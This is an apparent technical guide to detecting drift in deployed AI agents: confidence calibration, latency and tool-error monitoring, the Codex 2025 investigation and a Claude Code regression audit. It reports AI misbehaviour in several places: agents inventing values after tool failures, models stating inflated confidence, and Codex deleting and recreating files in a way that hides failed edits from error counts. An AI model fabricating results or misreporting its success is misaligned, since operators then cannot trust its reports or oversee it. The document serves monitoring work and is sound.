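Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven regression and machine-learning models on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The models predicted which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital and which would die within 30 days of admission. Davis and colleagues trained the kidney models on patients admitted in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

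The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the beginning, with a c-statistic of around 0.75 throughout. The c-statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed the injury had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the models increasingly overestimated risk. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, although patients got older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. All seven models drifted this way, but the random forests and neural networks drifted less than most of the regressions.

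EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, developed a larger gap. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

Errors like these matter most when a fixed threshold triggers an action. The veterans' hospitals also use the Care Assessment Needs score to predict hospitalisation or death for more than five million patients. According to an interview in HMP Global Learning Network, the share of flagged patients who had the predicted outcome fell by about 4% from 2016 to 2021.

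### How ranking can hold while calibration fails

Studies of agents usually call the c-statistic AUROC. It is the chance that a random successful task has a higher score than a random failed one. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score leaves it unchanged.

To check calibration, an analyst sorts tasks into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and plots the share that succeeded in each bin against the average confidence there. This is the reliability curve, and for a calibrated system it follows the diagonal. Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the distance from the diagonal:

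ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |s_b − c_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N tasks, s_b is the share that succeeded and c_b is the average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (c − y)² over all tasks, where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose an agent rates 500 tasks at 90% and 500 at 60%, and then gets worse at both kinds:

| | Before | After |
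|---|---|---|
| Successes among 500 tasks rated 90% | 450 | 400 |
| Successes among 500 tasks rated 60% | 300 | 200 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.225 |

Another 150 tasks fail, yet AUROC rises slightly. The Brier score gets worse for two reasons. If the true chance of success at confidence c is p, its expected value is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is miscalibration, which accounts for 0.025 of the increase in this example and would disappear if the confidence scores were corrected. The other 0.035 would remain, because outcomes are harder to predict when the chance of success is 80% than when it is 90%. The second term also shrinks as p falls below one half, so an agent that fails nearly every task and reports low confidence gets an excellent Brier score.

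Even a perfectly calibrated agent would show an ECE of about 0.03 by chance, given 100 tasks in each bin and success rates near 80%. ECE also doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident, so a drift monitor should plot average confidence minus the success rate as well. Errors on different kinds of task can cancel, so the combined curve may look fine when an agent is overconfident about gift refunds and too cautious about ordinary ones. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which followed surgical risk models from 2014 to 2023, notes that hospitals likewise monitor and update a single model for the whole patient population.

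A change in how often the outcome occurs is enough to spoil calibration without affecting the ranking. Let α be the overall rate of the outcome, and let f₁(z) and f₀(z) describe how often cases with and without the outcome receive score z. The formula that Stucchio gives on a personal blog can be written in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence:

odds of the outcome at score z = α/(1 − α) × f₁(z)/f₀(z).

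AUROC depends only on f₁ and f₀, so a change in α does not affect it. When kidney injury falls from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, α/(1 − α) is multiplied by 0.79. If nothing else had changed, the actual risk for a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have been about 16.5%. Davis found that overprediction in the veterans' hospitals rose as event rates fell, but also that the kidney models diverged from one another as the links between patients' characteristics and kidney injury changed.

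*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* isolated the effect of the event rate in a simulation. The average ranking score in the final period was 0.81 with or without updates to the model, but the unchanged model's predictions moved further from the true level at every check.

### A calibration curve that updates with each outcome

The simplest corrections assume that the scores are wrong in a regular way. Platt scaling fits a curve with two parameters,

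logit(q) = a + b · logit(c),

where logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)), c is the original confidence and q is the corrected one. With a = 0 and b = 1 nothing changes. A negative a lowers every score, and a b below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. *Perioperative risk scores* describes the pattern that calls for a low b: a model predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose observed risk is 75%, and near 0% where it is 25%. A model for a form of thyroid cancer, in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, had an AUROC near 0.90 on patients from another area but a slope b of only 0.304. With that slope and a = 0, a prediction of 90% would correspond to a true risk of 66%.

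A team could refit this curve every year, but it would then use an outdated curve for months after a sudden change. Davis (2019), in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, developed a curve that changes a little whenever a new outcome arrives. For the two-parameter version, one such step is

a ← a + η(y − q), b ← b + η(y − q) · logit(c),

where η sets how fast the curve moves. Take η = 0.05 and a curve that is correct so far. A failed task rated at 80% lowers the curve at that point to about 78.1%, and a successful one raises it to about 80.5%. While four out of five such tasks succeed, the steps roughly cancel. If only seven in ten succeed, the curve drifts down.

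The detector then tracks the gap between each original prediction and the current curve, keeping a window of recent gaps. When the newer part of the window shows clearly more miscalibration than the older part, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. The team can use the remaining cases to update the model. In simulations, these cases came mostly from after the drift began. A statistical test then compares possible updates and recommends a simple one unless a more complex one performs better.

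For a deployed agent, the outcome can arrive days later, as with refund complaints, and the curve lags by at least that long. For a team that already runs a CUSUM on its pass rate, running another on confidence minus outcome would be simpler.

### Where an agent's confidence comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that MarginLab uses. A second copy of the same model then inspected each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct.

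| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The reviewers ranked the patches only slightly better than chance. Estimates made before any work began had slightly higher AUROCs, between 0.53 and 0.64, but the differences weren't significant with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered ECE for all three models, including from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but roughly doubled the cost.

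*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found every model overconfident, though most models' confidence separated successes from failures better than chance. Several models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, by contrast, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell by about as much on the tasks Claude solved as on those it failed. An operator can't assume which way confidence will move during a task.

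The size of the gap also depends on the model and the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 90% on the same benchmark, so an agent that matched that score but claimed 77% would be underconfident. A model upgrade can therefore break calibration by raising the success rate while stated confidence stays the same.

Token probabilities are another source. The serving software computes them anyway, though many providers don't return them. They measure how sure the model was of its next words, which isn't the same as whether its plan will work or a tool will return the right data. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compared them with stated confidence and with a separate predictor that reads the probabilities across the whole trace. The predictor calculates 48 features, such as how confidence changes from step to step, and combines them in a logistic regression. The table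 gives results for tool-using agents on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and HLE, a harder set of expert questions:

| Source of confidence | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | HLE: ECE | HLE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own statement | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Token probabilities, whole trace | 0.414 | 0.649 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
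| Whole trace, rescaled | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.433 | 0.570 |
| Separate predictor | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On GPQA, the predictor improved both calibration and ranking. On HLE, it cut ECE to a twentieth of the figure for the agent's stated confidence but ranked tasks only slightly better, so it probably learned largely that the agent usually fails there. A judge model labelled task success, and its labels matched those of human experts 90–95% of the time, which limits what small differences in ECE can show.

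Operators who run the model on their own servers can also read its internal state. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state at the end of each action. They tested it with three small coding models on shell, database and Python tasks. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.80 for the predictor of Zhang and colleagues and 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities alone.

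Agreement between repeated runs is a fourth possibility. If five attempts at a refund all propose the same amount, that amount is more likely to be right, unless all five misread the policy in the same way. Even models from different companies can share errors. Kaddour and colleagues asked three such models to predict success or failure before starting work. The models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. If the agent has real tools, the repeated attempts also have to stop before they act, or the customer receives five refunds.

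Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model at every step according to how close its confidence was to the final outcome, using the Brier score. On simulated household tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent's confidence at the first step indicated which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less good at separating good and bad attempts at the same task, so it is better suited to deciding which tasks to hand to a person than to stopping an attempt halfway.

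That study also found that training can make token probabilities a misleading signal of success. Before training, they predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. Training raised them overall, and on two of the three sets of tasks they became higher on steps from failed attempts than on steps from successful ones. AUROC fell to 0.399 and 0.430 on those sets, which is worse than guessing. Hathidara also found that a formula using only the step number and output length ranked recorded steps with an AUROC of about 0.8. A confidence score that changes during a session may therefore reflect little more than how long the agent has been working.

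A team has to combine an agent's confidence scores for individual steps into one score for the task before comparing it with the outcome. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers using the last score, the average or the lowest. If an agent is 95% confident in nine steps and 40% confident in one that isn't the last, the last score is 95%, the average is 89.5% and the lowest is 40%. The average is misleading when a single wrong step can ruin the task. Changing the rule later creates an artificial jump in the calibration chart.

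### One thousand tasks rated at 80%

Suppose an agent acts without human review whenever its confidence is above 75%. Of 1,000 tasks it rated at 80%, 800 used to succeed, and now only 700 do. Unreviewed errors rise from 200 to 300. The agent's confidence hasn't changed, so a chart of its escalations looks normal. Reviewers would need to grade about 125 of these tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop in success rate.

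A threshold of 75% makes sense if an unreviewed error costs four times as much as a review and reviewers catch every error. At one unit per review, reviewing all 1,000 tasks costs 1,000 units. This used to prevent 200 errors worth 800 units, so it wasn't worthwhile. It now prevents 300 errors worth 1,200 units, so the team should review these tasks.

To find where the new threshold belongs, assume that the odds of success have fallen by the same factor at every confidence level. At 80% they went from 4 to 1 down to 7 to 3, a factor of 0.583, which gives this recalibration map:

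| Stated confidence | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|
| 75% | 64% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 84% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 95% | 92% |

The team can raise the threshold on stated confidence to 84%, or apply the map and leave the threshold at 75%. Both options lead to the same decisions because the map preserves the order of the tasks. Doing both would be a mistake, since the agent would then need a stated confidence of about 90% to act alone.

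The assumption of a single factor needs checking, because the success rate on tasks rated at 95% may not have changed, or may have fallen more than on other tasks. To check it, the team should grade some tasks at several levels of confidence and fit both parameters of the Platt curve. Until it has those grades, the team could reasonably send every task rated below 90% to review for a week or two, if the reviewers have time.

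### When people check mainly the doubtful tasks

A confidence threshold also determines which outcomes the team sees. Reviewers check the tasks below it, while those above it go unchecked unless a customer complains. The team therefore has the fewest reliable labels for high-confidence tasks, where an undetected decline does the most harm.

Suppose that in one week the agent states 80% confidence on 1,000 tasks and 60% on another 1,000, and that the true success rates are 70% and 60%. Reviewers check every task in the lower group and find that the stated confidence matches the success rate. In the upper group, 60 of the 300 failures and 20 of the 700 successes lead to complaints. The team would estimate that group's success rate at 25% if it looked only at the 80 tasks with complaints, and at 94% if it counted every task without a verified failure as a success, both far from the true 70%.

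The team can fix this by reviewing a random share of all tasks, whatever their confidence. If it reviewed 10% of the upper group, it would grade 100 tasks and find a success rate of about 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Weighting the two groups by their share of tasks, as with the gift refunds, gives an overall success rate of 65%. The unweighted average of all 1,100 grades is 61%, and it would change whenever the team changed its review rate.

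The software should choose the random tasks before anyone knows how they turned out, and the reviewer shouldn't see the confidence score, which could influence the grade. For tasks that people correct before the agent acts, the team must record whether the agent's original proposal was right. Otherwise low-confidence tasks appear to succeed almost every time, and a recalibration map fitted to those results would raise their scores. Hospitals face a similar problem when doctors treat a high-risk patient and prevent the injury, because the prediction then looks like a false alarm.

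### When recalibration hides a decline

After the team applies the map to the 1,000 tasks, the agent's stated confidence is 70%, which matches its success rate. The reliability curve is back on the diagonal, but the agent still fails 100 more tasks than it did before its success rate fell.

Scores can be well calibrated without distinguishing successes from failures. In one of Mammen and colleagues' tests, a small model succeeded on 22.5% of shell tasks, and its calibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.482. Their Brier score was 0.175, almost the same as the 0.174 (0.225 × 0.775) that would result from rating every task at 22.5%. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, which reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling can't improve the ranking, so the scores were no better at identifying bad patches.

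Recalibration is enough when the ranking still works and the agent does each kind of task as well as before. This can happen if customers bring harder cases, which the team can check by reweighting the success rates to the old mix of requests. It can also happen after an upgrade that changes how the model expresses confidence but not the quality of its work. In medicine, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that re-estimating the whole model never did better than recalibrating it, and often needed far more data. This suggests adjusting an agent's two Platt parameters before retraining a predictor with 48 features.

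If success has fallen because of a broken tool or a bad release, the team should raise the threshold to protect customers, repair the fault, and then remove the correction. If the map stayed in place after the agent returned to 80%, all 1,000 tasks would go to reviewers unnecessarily.

Automatic recalibration, like a rolling baseline, can hide a slow decline. If the system refits its map every week, the decline may never show up as more than a small calibration error. Frequent updating also adds noise. In the survival-model simulation, when the event rate stayed constant, the updated models were less well calibrated than the model that was not updated.

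A team that recalibrates should therefore keep the original map, continue to plot raw confidence against outcomes, and continue to compare the success rate for each task type with a fixed baseline. It should also track the share of tasks that the agent completes without review. When the agent's work gets worse and recalibration compensates, that share falls and the reviewers' queue grows, even though the calibration chart looks perfect.

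## Codex, October 2025: latency, timeouts and failed edits

In autumn 2025, more and more users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained that it was getting worse. The complaints increased around September 15, when OpenAI launched the model GPT-5-Codex. Neither OpenAI's main product metrics nor its staff's own use of Codex immediately showed a problem. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), published on October 31, describes a week-long, full-time search for the cause.

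The engineers attributed the complaints to several small faults and gradual changes in how Codex behaved and how people used it. They found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. OpenAI published few figures on the size of these faults and changes, so it's hard to judge how much of the dissatisfaction they explain.

### A week of searching

OpenAI first released a new version of the Codex client that let users label a session as a bug, a good result or a bad result, and engineers could trace each report to the hardware that had served the session. Anthropic's engineers had no such link when they tried to interpret the complaints about Claude in August. OpenAI's team was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day, while a smaller group proposed causes and tested them one by one.

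All OpenAI employees also switched to the setup that customers use, so that they would notice faults in it. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which are settings that turn a piece of software on for only some requests, and began removing 80 more. Sixty independent on/off flags allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, far too many to test.

Several checks found nothing important. The engineers reviewed over 100 code changes to the Responses API, the software that turns Codex's requests into tokens for the model, and compared the tokens it had produced over several months. The only difference they found was two extra newlines around the tool descriptions, which they judged harmless. Evaluations of client versions from 0.40 onwards, web search and two months of prompt changes showed no decline. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks it ran, so these evaluations rule out large effects more convincingly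 than small ones.

### Small faults and changing habits

To look for a hardware problem, OpenAI trained models to predict hourly user retention, meaning whether people kept using Codex. The inputs included the client version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. OpenAI also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines gave slightly worse results, which the retention analysis partly supported, and OpenAI removed them.

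Either method alone would have given weak evidence. Retention might differ because older machines serve different customers or run at different hours, and a slight difference in an evaluation could be noise. Retention data cover every user and don't require anyone to grade sessions, so they are useful for deciding which hardware to evaluate.

Early user feedback pointed to compaction. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the window and continues from the summary, so people don't have to restart the session. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance fell as a session was compacted more times. Each later summary was partly a summary of the previous one, so details could be lost each time. OpenAI changed the software to avoid these recursive summaries and added a warning that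 long conversations can make the model less accurate.

More frequent compaction can lower an agent's overall success rate even if no component gets worse, as a growing share of gift refunds did for the shop's agent. A probe set of short tasks would miss this decline. A monitor should therefore record the number of compactions in each session and compare success rates between sessions with the same number. Long sessions also tend to involve harder tasks, so measuring the harm from compaction requires running the same tasks with and without it.

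Failed edits were rarer. Codex edits files with apply_patch, a tool that takes a list of lines to remove and add. If the model writes an invalid patch, the harness asks it to try again. Some users reported that Codex instead deleted the file and created a new one. This works if both steps finish, but an interruption between them leaves the user without the file. OpenAI planned to limit such risky sequences in the harness and to train later models to avoid them. Deleting and recreating a file could lower the measured tool error rate, because both calls count as successful.

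OpenAI also found a bug in its constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model can choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and some answers switched language mid-sentence, such as an English explanation of some code that ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if every affected session had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than 0.25 percentage points. Detecting a drop of that size from a rate of 80% would take about 200,000 graded sessions, whereas a program that looks for unexpected characters can check every answer.

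Users were also connecting more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), although turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady. OpenAI recommended simpler setups based on its evaluations. Engineers could repair the sampling bug and remove the old hardware, but they could not reverse the growth in compaction and connected tools by rolling back a release.

### Faster calls, slower tasks

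Some users reported that tasks took much longer than expected, although OpenAI's measured latency had improved. In a few of the sessions users submitted, GPT-5-Codex retried commands with longer and longer timeouts. OpenAI had designed the model to be persistent, but its persistence was sometimes inefficient.

Suppose a coding task includes a test suite that needs 100 seconds to run. At first the agent allows enough time. Later, each model call gets one second faster, but the agent tries timeouts of 10, 30 and 60 seconds before it allows 120:

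| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 20 × 6 s = 120 s | 23 × 5 s = 115 s |
| Test runs that time out | None | 10 + 30 + 60 = 100 s |
| Test run that finishes | 100 s | 100 s |
| Other tool calls | 20 s | 20 s |
| Total | 240 s | 335 s |

The user waits 40% longer for a finished task, although every chart of individual calls shows an improvement. Model latency has fallen by a sixth, and the average test run has dropped from 100 seconds to 50 because the three failed runs ended early. The team therefore also needs a chart of the time from the user's request to the finished task.

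The time lost to retries depends on how quickly the timeout grows. If the timeout doubles each time, the failed attempts together take less than twice as long as the job. If it starts at 10 seconds and grows by 10 seconds each time, a 95-second job loses 450 seconds to failed attempts.

### A slowdown that the investigation missed

In January 2026 a user found another reason why some tasks were slow. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced the problem to a security measure that OpenAI had shipped on October 1 in version 0.43.0 of the client. Before the main program started, the measure deleted environment variables that other programs use to find their libraries. For some users, the commands that Codex ran could no longer find fast mathematics or GPU libraries and used slower ones without warning.

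In Fitch's test, a linear-algebra calculation took 0.239 seconds without the fault and 2.71 seconds with it, 11.3 times as long. Fitch puts the slowdown for some GPU work at 100 to 300 times but gives no timings. In its release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI confirms the fault and the fix and credits Fitch's report. The same release added more monitoring counters.

This fault shipped two weeks after the mid-September complaints, so it can't explain them, and it affected only people with certain library setups. But OpenAI's October evaluations didn't reveal the fault, even though they covered client versions from before and after the change. Ordinary coding tasks rarely depend on such libraries, and OpenAI reported scores and token use for these evaluations but no running times.

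A simple probe could have found the slowdown by comparing how long the same calculation takes in an ordinary terminal and through the agent, on machines set up like those of the team's customers.

### Comparing two latency distributions

Engineers measure latency with percentiles because an average can hide a few very slow calls among thousands of fast ones. Half of all calls finish within the median time, 95% within the 95th percentile (p95) and 99% within p99. Slow calls matter more to an agent than to a web page because one agent task makes many calls. In a task with 20 independent calls, there is a 64% chance that at least one is slower than p95.

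Consider an order lookup with a median of 0.4 seconds. After a release, 2% of the lookups hang until they reach a 60-second timeout:

| | Median | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.40 s | 0.91 s | 1.28 s |
| After the release | 0.41 s | 1.02 s | 60 s |

The difference between the two periods is negligible at the median and almost a minute at p99.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distributions at once. Let F₁(t) and F₂(t) be the shares of calls in each period that finish within t seconds. The test uses the largest gap between them,

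D = max |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|.

With n calls in each period, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). For 1,000 calls, this threshold is 0.061. The hanging lookups move 2% of the calls, so they produce a D of only 0.02 and the test misses them. Detecting them would take about 9,200 calls in each period.

With very large samples, the test instead flags differences too small to matter. At a million calls per period, the threshold falls to 0.0019. If every lookup took 1% longer, or 4 milliseconds at the median, D would be about 0.008, four times the threshold. The result would be highly significant, but no customer would notice the delay. The test checks for any difference between the two distributions, and real distributions almost always differ because the mix of requests changes from day to day.

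A team should therefore decide in advance how large a slowdown matters, such as 0.2 seconds at the median or five seconds at p99, and raise an alarm only if the data show a larger one. A small delay can matter if it recurs often. OpenAI found a caching problem that could add 50 milliseconds to each request, or one second over 20 requests.

High percentiles also need more data than the median. An estimate of p99 from 1,000 calls depends mainly on the slowest ten, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly the 984th to the 996th call, ranked from fastest to slowest. Calls in the same session often share a server, so the real uncertainty is larger. The team can estimate this uncertainty by resampling whole sessions many times and recalculating the percentile each time.

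The team can't simply average percentiles from different servers. Each server should export a histogram, which counts the calls in each range of durations, so that the team can add the counts together and calculate a joint percentile. *package mcpconv*, the documentation of a library for OpenTelemetry's MCP measurements, includes such a histogram for the time between the client sending a request and receiving the response. Timeouts need a separate chart, because cutting a tool's timeout from 60 seconds to 5 sharply lowers p99 while causing more calls to fail.

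### Sorting errors and counting retries

A single error rate for all tools is hard to act on, because different errors call for different responses:

| Error | Example | What an increase suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | The order database doesn't answer | A fault or overload in the tool |
| Bad arguments | The agent sends a date in the wrong format | A change in the model, the prompt or the tool's required format |
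| Rate limit | The payment service rejects calls above its hourly quota | More traffic, or an agent that retries too often |
| Correct refusal | The refund tool rejects a return after the deadline | Different requests, or an agent that misapplies the policy |

The Model Context Protocol uses coarser categories. Its *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, which include failed API calls, invalid arguments and breaches of business rules. A server reports tool execution errors inside a normal result, with the field isError set to true. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* describes a tool error as a successful result at the protocol level, so a monitor that counts only failed protocol responses will miss it.

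A change to the protocol can also move errors from one chart to another. The Model Context Protocol reclassified invalid arguments from protocol errors to tool errors so that the model could read the message and correct its call. After a server adopts the change, protocol errors fall and tool errors rise, even if the agent makes the same mistakes as before.

Logging libraries don't always record these errors. In a GitHub issue, the user strawgate reported that FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, recorded no error type, although OpenTelemetry's conventions call for the value "tool_error" when isError is true. That value covers every kind of tool error, so a team has to add its own categories to tell them apart. OpenTelemetry allows custom values but recommends keeping the number of distinct values small.

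Retries need to be measured separately. If an agent fails three times and then succeeds, the success rate is 25% per call and 100% per task. If each attempt fails independently with probability q, the agent needs 1/(1 − q) attempts on average to succeed. If q rises from 10% to 40%, the average rises from 1.11 to 1.67 attempts, so each attempt would have to take a third less time for tasks to take the same time.

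To stop loops, the CNCF engineers block identical consecutive calls. That rule would miss Codex's retries if the timeout is one of the arguments, because the timeout was different each time. A monitor should ignore such settings when checking whether one call is a retry of another.

### Successful calls with wrong results

A web service returns status code 200 when it handles a request without an error, but the data it returns may not be what the agent asked for. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research services with requests containing plausible mistakes. Ten services ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered query, which was up to 691 times too large. Six of the 14 services that could be tested for page limits returned fewer records than requested without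 reporting an error.

A shop's agent could make the same mistake when it asks how many June orders had refunds. If the service ignores the refund filter, the agent receives the number of all June orders. Dip and colleagues catch this with a check that doesn't require the right answer:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

If there were 1,000 orders in June and 40 had refunds, a working service returns 40 orders with refunds and 960 without, which add up to 1,000. A service that ignores the second filter returns 1,000 both times, for a total of 2,000 instead of 1,000. The check takes two extra queries for each count and misses any fault that leaves the sum correct.

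Warning the agent about a failed check barely reduced wrong answers. Across seven open-weight models, agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a hidden fault, and in 70.1% when the harness added a warning. Telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. When the harness withheld the suspect number, 1.7% of answers were wrong, and the agents mostly reported that they couldn't determine the count. Withholding the number therefore protects customers from false answers but doesn't give them the right one. The share of results that fail such checks is a useful signal for a drift monitor, because it can rise while every status code stays at 200.

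Agents also make up answers when a tool returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. This happened mainly when the tool's response didn't indicate a failure. One extra sentence in the prompt, naming a failure state for the agent to report, cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten and produced a marker that a program can count.

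Wu (2026) documented 22 silent failures over about eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs roughly 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a logging bug saved an error page among the assistant's source material, and the model wrote the user a report on a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing. *When Errors Become Narratives* covers only failures that the automated checks had initially missed, so this percentage doesn't apply to failures in general. No independent reviewer classified the failures.

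Wu also found that 67 checks had run empty commands for months and could never have failed. The remedy was to break the system deliberately and see whether each check raised an alarm. Any team that relies on tool monitoring should do the same, for example by making a test tool return an empty list.

Simple counts help as well. If an order search finds nothing for 2% of queries one week and 15% the next, someone should look into it even if all the responses are valid. Malformed results are easier to detect when a tool declares an output schema, a description of the fields and data types it returns. MCP requires servers to follow any schema they declare and recommends that clients check results against it. This check can catch a missing refund amount but not an incorrect one.

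### When the tool itself changes

Tools change often enough to need regular checks. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. Liu and colleagues also tested remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Those servers came from a public hosting platform, so a company's own or paid tools may be more stable.

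To measure the effect on agents, the researchers had a language model alter 123 servers in ways that developers had altered real ones. For example, a tool that searches for train tickets gained a minimum-price argument and a longer description. On tasks across the altered servers, GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools seriously hurt performance, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. This supports OpenAI's advice to connect few tools.

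A monitor can catch such changes by fetching the list of tools on a schedule and computing a hash of each tool's name, description and argument schema. A hash is a short code that changes if any character in the text changes. Engineers can then compare the date a hash changed with the date quality dropped. MCP servers can also announce changes to their tool list, but only clients that subscribe receive the notice.

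A tool's behaviour can also change while its description stays the same. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested two versions of DBHub, which connects agents to databases. With read-only mode on, the older version carried out a call that changed the database, while the newer one rejected the same call. The relevant description was identical in both versions, so comparing its hashes would not have detected the change.

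Even a rollback can expose private code. In version 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server, a call that gives only a name creates a private repository, but in version 1.3 the same call creates a public one. If an agent prepares the call under version 1.4 and an operator rolls back to 1.3 before it runs, the agent publishes code that should have stayed private. Kim and Kang found that stating the private setting explicitly prevented this. A team should state such settings in every call, log which server version handled it, and regularly make a few test calls whose effects a program can check.

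### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry's conventions cover part of this. Each operation gets a span, a record with a start and an end time. A run of the agent produces a span called invoke_agent, and each tool call produces one called execute_tool, followed by the tool's name. The version that OpenTelemetry published before it moved the conventions to their own repository leaves several things for the team to add:

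| To monitor | Field in the conventions | What the team should add |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of error | Error type | Categories for bad arguments, rate limits and correct refusals |
| Retries | Identifiers for the call and the conversation | Attempt number and timeout |
| Empty or wrong results | Tool result, if someone turns recording on | Number of records, and whether the result passed its checks |
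| Changed tools | Tool description | Hash of the full definition, and the server's version |

The conventions also have a field for the full definitions of available tools, but OpenTelemetry advises against filling it by default because it can be large. A hash of the definitions takes almost no space. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace.

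Two services in the same company may record the same event under different names, because OpenTelemetry tells older logging libraries to keep their existing field names until an operator opts in to the new ones. Teams should check the new repository before building charts, since the project no longer maintains the old page, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. They should also group their charts by tool and error type, and leave session identifiers in the traces. The CNCF engineers warn that labelling metrics by session can create so many series that the metrics server crashes.

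## Claude Code, spring 2026: a change in how the agent used its tools

An agent can start using its tools differently, for instance by reading fewer files before it edits one, without any call failing or becoming slower. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code measured such a change in their own logs.

On April 2, Stella Laurenzo filed an issue on Claude Code's GitHub page. In its title, she blamed February's updates for making the agent unusable for complex engineering, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the GitHub account to Laurenzo. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) gives the issue number, 42796, and credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. The full text is on GitHub as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik,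 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from logs of its own sessions.

The logs run from January 30 to April 1 and cover 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, in which the model reasons before it acts. The work was systems programming, including GPU drivers, and the agent often ran for half an hour or more without help.

### What the audit measured

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
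|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Reads as a share of all tool calls | 46.5% | 37.7% | 31.0% |
| Edits as a share of all tool calls | 7.1% | 13.2% | 15.4% |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

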